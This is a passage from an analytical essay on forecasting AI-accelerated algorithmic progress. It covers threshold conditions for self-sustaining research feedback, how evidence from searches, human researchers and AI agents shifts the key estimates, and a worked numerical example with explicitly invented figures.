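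Cunningham and colleagues suggest a similar trial in which teams receive random amounts of both labour and compute. Since this would be expensive, they also suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. Managers' guesses would be weaker evidence than a trial but would cost almost nothing to collect.

### Whether the loop is strong enough today

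Cunningham and colleagues ask how strongly AI already speeds up its own development. In their model, progress accelerates by itself if

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1.

They set the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They estimate the last term at 6.5, so the middle term must be above 1/6.5. This means each additional point on the index has to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent.

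Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still doubtful. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, or about 9 percent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very probably overestimated the gain. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, although it seems to be getting stronger.

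The conclusion is sensitive to the rate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates for the frontier that range from 2.5-fold to 10-fold a year. If research effort still triples, the threshold is 18 percent per point at the 2.5-fold rate and 7 percent at the 10-fold rate. The reported gain of 9 percent, if real, would be enough at the 10-fold rate but not at the 2.5-fold rate.

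The calculation also covers all the ways AI helps researchers, including by writing code, so it is a poor guide to what agents could discover alone.

An acceleration might also be brief. Suppose training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute to zero, total efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI will probably be better at improving some parts of training than others. The agents' record so far fits this expectation, since they have done best on problems where solutions can be scored quickly and automatically.

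Fixed compute could limit capability in another way. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, capability is

C = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A is larger than T, better algorithms add nothing until developers have more compute. The transformer's growing advantage at larger scales is a milder example. But researchers may have found mostly methods that work at large scale because they were looking for them, and they might find others if compute stopped growing.

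### What each kind of evidence changes

The table shows how the evidence from searches, human researchers and agents should move each estimate. The strengths are judgements, because nobody has measured them.

| Evidence | Stock | r | Reach of automated researchers | Cost of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches over architecture spaces | Slightly lower, for rearrangements of known layers only | No change | No change | Higher |
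| Searches over programs | Lower for large, simple changes to AdamW; otherwise almost no change | No change | Almost no change | Higher |
| Discoveries by people | Somewhat higher, but still very uncertain | Lower at fixed compute | No change | Higher |
| Experiments with agents | Almost no change | Almost no change | Higher for known ideas, still low for new ones | Higher for open-ended research, lower for problems with quick scores |

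Estimates of the size of the stock should change least. The complete census of one architecture space showed what that space contained, and the search that found Lion makes it unlikely that adding one line would greatly improve AdamW on small tasks. Neither result reveals much beyond those cases. Muon shows that the search space was missing a useful family of methods. If such a find were twice as likely with a large stock as with a small one, it would raise the probability of a large stock from 50 to 67 percent. That is a moderate change, and the gains from Muon are also moderate.

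Forecasters should estimate r from long records of research effort and results, because a single search's falling yield is a poor guide to it. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the efficiency gains in language models to changes that help more at larger scales. This is a fairly strong reason to expect a lower r when compute stops growing, though it rests on long extrapolations. Davidson and Houlden's reduction from 3 to 1.7 already accounts for part of this effect, so a forecaster who adopts their estimate should not subtract the full effect again.

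Blind searches provide hardly any evidence about what automated researchers can discover, because automated researchers work very differently. Experiments with agents provide much more. Newer models recover more of the known improvements and can make structural changes, so the range of what they can find is clearly growing. The evidence on whether they can find new ideas is weaker, because most agents had little time and kept only changes that helped immediately. A forecaster should still lower the probability that today's agents would soon find an improvement comparable to Muon by themselves, but should not apply the same reduction to models several generations ahead.

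The different kinds of evidence agree most that reliable testing takes a lot of compute. Weight sharing misranked architectures, programs in the search that found Lion overfitted to the small tasks used to test them, optimizers lost much of their advantage in larger models, and agents built on results that were only noise. Each of these problems increases the compute needed for a reliable test, so a forecaster should be fairly confident that good proposals alone won't bring rapid progress in architectures or pre-training. This argument is much weaker for work such as speeding up a finished program, where a test can take seconds.

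### A worked forecast

An example with invented numbers shows how the four quantities are related. A forecaster thinks the stock is equally likely to be rich, with 10 doublings of efficiency, or poor, with 1. In either case, a blind search can reach only 0.2 doublings, an efficiency gain of about 15 percent, because it finds only simple changes to existing methods. Every 100 units of effort uncover half of the gains the search can still reach.

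An automated researcher can reach 30 percent of the stock, which is worth 3 doublings if the stock is rich and 0.3 if it is poor. Within a year it finds every idea it can reach, but the laboratory has only enough compute in that time to confirm one doubling's worth of ideas at full size.

The blind search finds 0.100 doublings of efficiency after 100 units of effort, 0.150 after 200 and 0.1875 after 400. The last doubling of effort added 0.0375 doublings, so someone who reads the yield as r would put r at about 0.04. At that rate, 16 times as much effort, or four more doublings, would add another 0.15 doublings of efficiency, or 11 percent. This prediction is too high for the blind search, which has less than 1 percent left to find, and too low for the automated researcher with either stock.

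The blind search would have produced the same result whether the stock of undiscovered algorithms was rich or poor, so by Bayes' rule the odds are still even. Another forecaster is therefore wrong to assume a rich stock on the grounds that the search was weak and the best ideas must remain undiscovered.

| Method | Predicted gain over the year |
|---|---|
| Reading the blind search's yield as r | 11 percent |
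| Taking its failure as proof of a rich stock, and ignoring tests | 8-fold |
| Estimating all four quantities separately | Even odds of 2-fold and 23 percent |

In the last row, the gain is twofold if the stock is rich, because the laboratory can confirm only one of the three doublings. With twice as much compute for tests, the gain would be fourfold. If the stock is poor, the extra compute makes no difference, because the laboratory could already test everything the researcher found.

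The automated researcher's result would also show which stock is real. In this example, any gain above 23 percent that holds at full size would rule out the poor stock, which the blind search could not do no matter how long it ran.
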